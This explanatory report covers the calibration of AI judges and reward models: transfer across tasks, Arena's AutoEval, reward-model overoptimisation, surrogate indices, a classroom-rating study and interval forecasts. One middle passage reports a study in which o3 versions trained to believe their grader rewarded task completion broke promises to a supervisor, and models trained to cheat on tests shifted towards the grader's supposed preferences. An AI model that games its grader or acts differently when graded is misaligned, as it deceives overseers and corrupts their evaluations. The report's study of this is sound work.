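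Warning signs that need fewer labels are not very reliable. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges state the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted corrections to these probabilities on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarising, in 1,176 combinations. The difference in the share of right answers between the two tasks was at best weakly related to how badly a correction did. The correlation was only 0.25 with one answering model and 0.09 with another, and neither was clearly above zero.

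They also proved that no method can guarantee a good calibration from unlabelled answers alone. Suppose the new answers all look the same to the judge, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are correct. Any method must return the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

A few labels from the new task helped considerably. Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction, made the probabilities worse in 34% of the main set of transfers when fitted on the old task, but in 12% when fitted on 16 labels from the new one. Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, was safer in both cases, at 13% and 9%. Most of the judges were small, and the labels came from fixed rules, unit tests and a small model, not from people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge, followed the same pattern with Platt scaling.

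### A reward model in place of Arena's voters

A judge trained on many human votes can stay accurate on new systems, at least for a while. Arena now offers AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site to estimate a new model's rating before enough people have voted on it. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model's scores to estimate the probability that each new answer would win. It then combines these simulated votes with people's votes on other models. The site labels such ratings as AutoEval and updates them as human votes arrive.

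To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate every model released afterwards. These ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from human votes, and most fell well within the confidence intervals of the human ones. A high rank correlation is fairly easy to reach when some models are much better than others, so Arena's comparisons of individual pairs are more informative. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in a pair over 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On an Elo-like scale, 10 points corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%.

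This is much better than the fiction judge's result, and the training data are a likely reason. AutoEval's reward model was trained on data from the same public whose votes it predicts, with the same kinds of prompts, whereas the fiction judge was trained on old stories and applied to much newer ones. Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models.

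Arena still expects to keep retraining the reward model. Users' expectations change, and as models improve, obvious failures become rarer and the remaining differences harder to detect. The test covers only models released within months of the training data, so it doesn't show how quickly an old reward model loses accuracy. It also doesn't show what would happen if developers began training their models to score well on AutoEval.

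### Selecting and training against a judge

Optimising for a judge's approval breaks a calibration faster than ordinary change does, because it favours the answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a developer shows users only the answers that the judge in the running example accepts. People accept 82% of these answers (108 of 132), up from 60%, so the filter is useful. But the judge now accepts 100% of what users see. Subtracting the old six-point bias gives an estimate of 94% for human acceptance, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible 117%. On these answers, the judge's sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its verdicts no longer help distinguish answers people accept from those they reject.

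A curve that predicts the human label from the judge's verdict is still correct after this filter. It still predicts that people will accept 82% of the answers the judge accepts, because the developer selected answers by the verdict alone. Training can make even this curve wrong, because it changes what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot learns new kinds of wrong answers that the judge accepts, people will accept fewer than 82% of the accepted answers.

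Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models to score well on a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

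For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model originally wrote. α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit disappears. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score that a given proxy would lead to. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise the proxy. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

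Using a gold model makes the true score easy to measure, but the model only stands in for people. AlpacaFarm found the same rise and fall with human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train the proxies. The results fitted the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% over that range. More labels for the proxy therefore help, but with strongly diminishing returns.

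In these experiments, the language model finds the proxy's errors by trial and error. A model that has learned to reason about its grader could look for them deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's claimed the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers, so that the copies couldn't imitate a described behaviour.

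Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers saw a similar trend with harmless preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's supposed preference also rose, from 33 to 86 points, after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

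The o3 versions were not the released model, and graders of code differ from judges of chatbot answers. But if a model adapts its answers to what it expects a grader will reward, the judge's error rates may depend on whether the model expects to be graded, and by whom. A correction based on human labels of test answers could then be wrong for answers to ordinary users, even though the same model wrote both.

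## From a judged score to an effect on people

A judge can predict people's ratings accurately and still be a poor guide to whether a product helps them. For a high score to mean a benefit, the score has to predict how people rate an answer, the rating has to predict what they do, and what they do has to be good for them. Correcting the scores with human ratings addresses only the first of these conditions. A patient may still rate an answer about back pain highly and never do the exercises, or do them and get worse.

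Predictions also weaken along the chain. If each of the three links has a correlation of 0.7 and each stage depends only on the one before it, the score and the benefit correlate at 0.7³, or about 0.34, and the score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in benefit.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients survive, so they use a surrogate, a stand-in they can measure sooner, such as the size of a tumour. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several surrogates into one forecast of the long-term outcome.

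The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and how the surrogates changed, but not the long-term outcome. The second records surrogates and long-term outcomes, but not who received the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to estimate the expected long-term outcome for each combination of surrogates and background characteristics, which is called the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

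Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In a linear model fitted to the second dataset, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

The forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

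- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and untreated groups are comparable once researchers adjust for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates.
- **Comparability:** the same surrogates and background characteristics predict the same outcome in both datasets.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Smaller classes may also raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. This can't be checked with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

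Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early records predict later employment. Using six quarters of data, they came close to the measured nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller. But few surrogates are as closely related to the outcome as early employment is to later employment.

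*Causal Judge Evaluation* applies the same idea to model judges, with the judge's score as the surrogate. Surrogacy is a strong assumption here because a new version of a chatbot affects users through its answers rather than the score, which they never see. The score therefore has to capture everything about those answers that matters for the outcome. GPT-5 supplied the labels in the paper's main experiment, so the results don't show whether the judge's scores predict human ratings, let alone effects on users.

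### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a surrogate but harm the outcome even though the two are positively correlated, which is called the surrogate paradox. For example, a support chatbot might receive equal numbers of simple and difficult problems. A new version sounds more confident, which raises the judge's score by 5 points but makes users less likely to notice a wrong step.

| | Old score | Old share solved | New score | New share solved |
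|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 80 | 90% | 85 | 86% |
| Difficult problems | 60 | 50% | 65 | 46% |
| Average | 70 | 70% | 75 | 66% |

With either version, answers with higher scores solve more problems. In the old data, answers that score 20 points higher have a solution rate 40 points higher, or 2 points for each point of score. Based on that slope, the solution rate should rise by 10 points with the new version, but it falls by 4 points.

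The forecast fails for two reasons. First, the old correlation came from the difficulty of the problems, which affects both the score and the chance of a solution. If the score didn't predict solutions among equally difficult problems, adjusting for difficulty would lower the forecast from 10 points to zero. Second, the harm from overconfidence doesn't lower the score, so even the adjusted forecast would miss the 4-point loss.

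Hidden causes are harder to adjust for. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that they can bias a forecast even when the whole long-term effect passes through the surrogates. An online service might then see short-term engagement rise but fewer users stay in the long term.

### How often effects reverse

Online platforms have extensive experience with surrogates, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the target measure itself over a shorter period, such as daily users after one week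 instead of six months.

In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision based on two months. Agreement was this high partly because many experiments had no clear effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision at least that often. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on a surrogate index, 79% also showed a significant gain after two months. These were 65% of all the changes with a significant two-month gain.

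These results are about using early behaviour to predict later behaviour. A model judge's score is further from the outcome than early behaviour is, and a platform cannot get that score by measuring the outcome sooner.

Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content, which is what many judges are supposed to measure. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking system that demoted clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.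 A company that tests a better chatbot by counting messages in the first week could therefore reject a real improvement.

### Classroom ratings and pupils' learning

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether models rate teaching as experts do and whether the models' ratings are associated with a benefit. They used data on about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US school districts. Trained experts had rated the lessons from video. Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of lesson segments and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. They tested each model with three prompts: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail from the rubric.

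The measure of benefit was each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much the teacher's pupils learned in a year compared with what their earlier results, background and other factors would predict.

Hardy and Kim used Kendall's tau to compare ratings with learning. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs of lessons that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. A tau of −0.2 means the two measures order 40% of the pairs the same way and 60% the opposite way. The main analysis covered four aspects of teaching.

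| Aspect of teaching | Experts' ratings and learning | Models' ratings and learning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.29) |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) |
| Precision of mathematical language | 0.12 | −0.18 (−0.23 to −0.13) |
| Dealing with pupils' mistakes | 0.02 | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.18) |

The models' figures are averaged across models and adjusted for the class, the school and how typical the lesson was of the teacher. The experts' figures lack these adjustments, so the two columns can be compared in sign but not in size. For the other three aspects, the models' tau was between −0.12 and −0.21.

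The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts' ratings. Each model's ratings of different aspects also tended to rise and fall together more than the experts' did, as if the models applied one general impression of good teaching to everything. Models that agreed more with the experts didn't do better at tracking learning, and in many cases their ratings had a more negative relationship with it. A few smaller or older models tracked learning slightly better while agreeing less with the experts. Hardy and Kim think these models often ignored the rubric and responded to superficial features that happened to go with learning. Models that reason at length before answering were no better at matching the experts or tracking learning.

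Combining models often made the relationship with learning worse. One method weighted each model by its results on a test of teaching knowledge. For ratings of how teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes, this moved the median tau from about −0.15 for individual models to −0.28. (The −0.15 comes from the simpler analysis, without the adjustments in the table.) Another method kept only the lessons on which all the models in a group gave the same rating, and it produced tau values below −0.2 for behaviour management. One would expect this if the models share an error.

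Hardy and Kim also examined how much a better choice of model or prompt could help. They standardised the models' ratings and the value-added scores, squared the difference between them, and divided the variation in this error among its sources. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation. This 15% included 7% for the model, 2% for the prompt, 2% for particular combinations of the two, and 4% for models or prompts that did better on some aspects of teaching than on others.

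Some of the other 85% also depends on the model. Another 19% came from how particular models rated particular aspects of particular transcripts, and 14% from how particular combinations of model and prompt rated particular transcripts. Switching models would change these errors, but nobody could predict whether the change would be an improvement. The prompt's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, because the study used only three kinds of prompt. The evidence for a shared error is stronger when the analysis keeps the direction of the errors, which raises the share common to all models and prompts on a given aspect of a given transcript from 4% to 12%.

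Value-added scores are a noisy standard. Hardy and Kim compare their accuracy to that of year-to-year predictions of a baseball pitcher's results. Each score covers a teacher's whole year, while a model rated only part of one lesson, so even a perfect rating of that segment would correlate only weakly with the score. The scores also reflect only what tests measure. Trained experts had weak results too, which shows that a single lesson provides little information about these scores.

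Noise and missing information would normally pull tau towards zero, not below it, so the models' lack of the video that the experts saw wouldn't alone explain a negative relationship. Something about the lessons may explain it. Hardy and Kim concede that the test set may contain hidden confounding, and every model rated the same lessons, so averaging over 16 models can't remove the effect of an unusual selection. The data also come from a single subject and age group. The study does show that agreement with experts was not enough to identify the classes that learned most. It doesn't show that following the models' advice would reduce learning, because no teacher changed anything in response to a model's rating.

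### A ranking that held up in a live experiment

In a more favourable case, Divekar ranked three search systems using an AI judge and 100 human labels, and a live experiment, or A/B test, confirmed the order. The labelling took experts only two hours. The top-ranked version raised daily sales by 407 basis points, or about 4.1%, and the click-through rate by 571 basis points.

This is one success, and a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six. The result is evidence only for a judge combined with human labels, because the raw scores had not separated the versions. Sales are a form of behaviour, but they measure the benefit to the shop more directly than the benefit to its customers.

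In search, a judged score should nevertheless predict behaviour fairly well, because the judge assesses whether a product matches what the customer typed, and customers can act on a good match within seconds. In Bing's experiment, less relevant results eventually drove users away, which supports the same link. In the classroom study, by contrast, the outcome built up over a year and depended on many things that a transcript doesn't contain.

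### Forecasting an effect from past comparisons

A company that has measured effects on people before can use those results to forecast the next effect. For each past comparison of two versions, it records the gain in judged score and the effect measured in an experiment. It fits a line that predicts the effect from the gain. Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners generally prefer to learn surrogates from experiments this way. Ordinary user data can mislead because, for example, people with more free time use a service more both now and later.

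Suppose a company has 12 past comparisons with an average judged gain of 6 points. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and passes through the origin, so the predicted effect on the human measure is half the judged gain. The residual standard deviation is 2 points. A new version has a judged gain of 6 points, so its predicted effect is 3 points.

A 95% prediction interval has to cover both the scatter of individual effects and the uncertainty about the line. For a new comparison at the average judged gain, it extends to either side by

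2.228 × √(2² + 2²/12) ≈ 4.6 points

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which is the 12 comparisons minus the two numbers that define the line. The next measured effect should therefore lie between −1.6 and 7.6 points.

Part of the scatter is noise in the human measurements, which would vary even if the true effects fell exactly on the line. If this noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the true effects scatter by √(2² − 1.2²), or 1.6 points. The interval for the true effect is then

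3 ± 2.228 × √(1.6² + 2²/12) ≈ 3 ± 3.8 points

or −0.8 to 6.8. Where the human measurements are ratings, the 1.2 points must include the variation between raters as well as between answers.

Both intervals include zero, but launching the new version could still be a good decision. Under the same assumptions, the true effect has roughly a 95% chance of being positive. That may be enough if a harmful change would be easy to reverse, but the company should run the experiment if such a change would do serious damage.

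Even with an unlimited number of past comparisons, the interval for the true effect would still be about ± 3.1 points, because the same judged gain leads to different effects in different cases. A larger judged gain would do more to rule out a true effect of zero. If past judged gains had a standard deviation of 4 points, a gain of 10 would predict a true effect of about 5 ± 4.0 points.

The calculation assumes a straight line, normally distributed scatter of constant size around it, and a known amount of measurement noise. It treats the judged gains as exact, although noise in them would flatten the slope. It also assumes that the 12 comparisons are independent, which they aren't if they all share one baseline version, and that the next comparison will resemble them. If the company ran experiments only on the versions with the highest judged gains, or has since begun training its chatbot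 to score well with the judge, the old line may no longer apply.

### Learning from errors on past tasks

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) also uses past errors but doesn't assume a linear relationship or normally distributed scatter. For each past task, such as estimating one chatbot's pass rate, the evaluator subtracts the judge's result from the human result. For a new task, the evaluator adds the range of these gaps to the judge's result, without new human labels.

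In the simplest version, with T past tasks and a 95% interval, the evaluator sorts the gaps and uses those at positions 0.025 × (T + 1), rounded down, and 0.975 × (T + 1), rounded up. With 39 past chatbots, these are the smallest and largest gaps. If the human pass rate ranged from 1 to 10 points below the judge's, and the judge passes 66% of a new chatbot's answers, the interval runs from 56% to 65%. It excludes the judge's figure of 66% because the judge passed more answers than people did for every past chatbot.

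The method can't give a finite 95% interval with fewer than 39 past tasks. The full range of 12 past gaps gives only about 85% confidence. The regression could give a 95% interval from 12 comparisons because it assumed a shape for the scatter.

The central assumption is task exchangeability, which means that the past tasks and the new one could have come in any order. Knowing which task is new must give no information about the likely size of its gap. This fails if newer chatbots exploit the judge's weaknesses more than older ones did, so it is still useful to test a calibration on each new system. Tan and Zrnic offer a version that gives more weight to similar past tasks. They prove that its coverage falls only by an amount that depends on how far the tasks are from being exchangeable, but an evaluator usually can't measure that amount.

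Even when the assumption is true, the guarantee holds only on average across tasks. A method with 95% coverage could nearly always fail for an unusual kind of chatbot that makes up 5% of the total, provided it nearly always works for the rest.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 280,737 Arena comparisons, each with a human vote and a verdict from Arena's reward model. They left out each of 73 models in turn and estimated its human win rate from the reward model's verdicts and the gaps between judged and human win rates for the other models. Intervals that treated the verdicts as human votes should have contained the human win rate for 90% of the models, but contained it for 19%. The simplest version of the new method covered 91.8%, with a median width of 3.2 percentage points. A more cautious version, which allows for sampling error in the human votes, covered all 73, with a median width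 of 6.7 points.

Leaving out one model at a time lets newer models help correct older ones, which a real forecast can't do. Tan and Zrnic ran two more realistic tests on opinion surveys, using only earlier surveys to correct later ones. In the first, they used errors in GPT-3.5's simulated answers to a 2016 US election survey to correct its simulated answers for 2020. The corrected intervals contained the real average in 97% of 33 cases, compared with 3% without the correction, but their median width was 29.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second test, they used earlier surveys of presidential approval to correct GPT-4o's simulated answers for two later ones, and all eight forecast intervals contained the real results.

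All of these tests predict votes or survey answers. The method could also forecast sales or learning gains if the evaluator first uses separate data to set a conversion from judged points to the outcome. But this would require dozens of past experiments that measured the outcome, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have a large, representative collection of long experiments.
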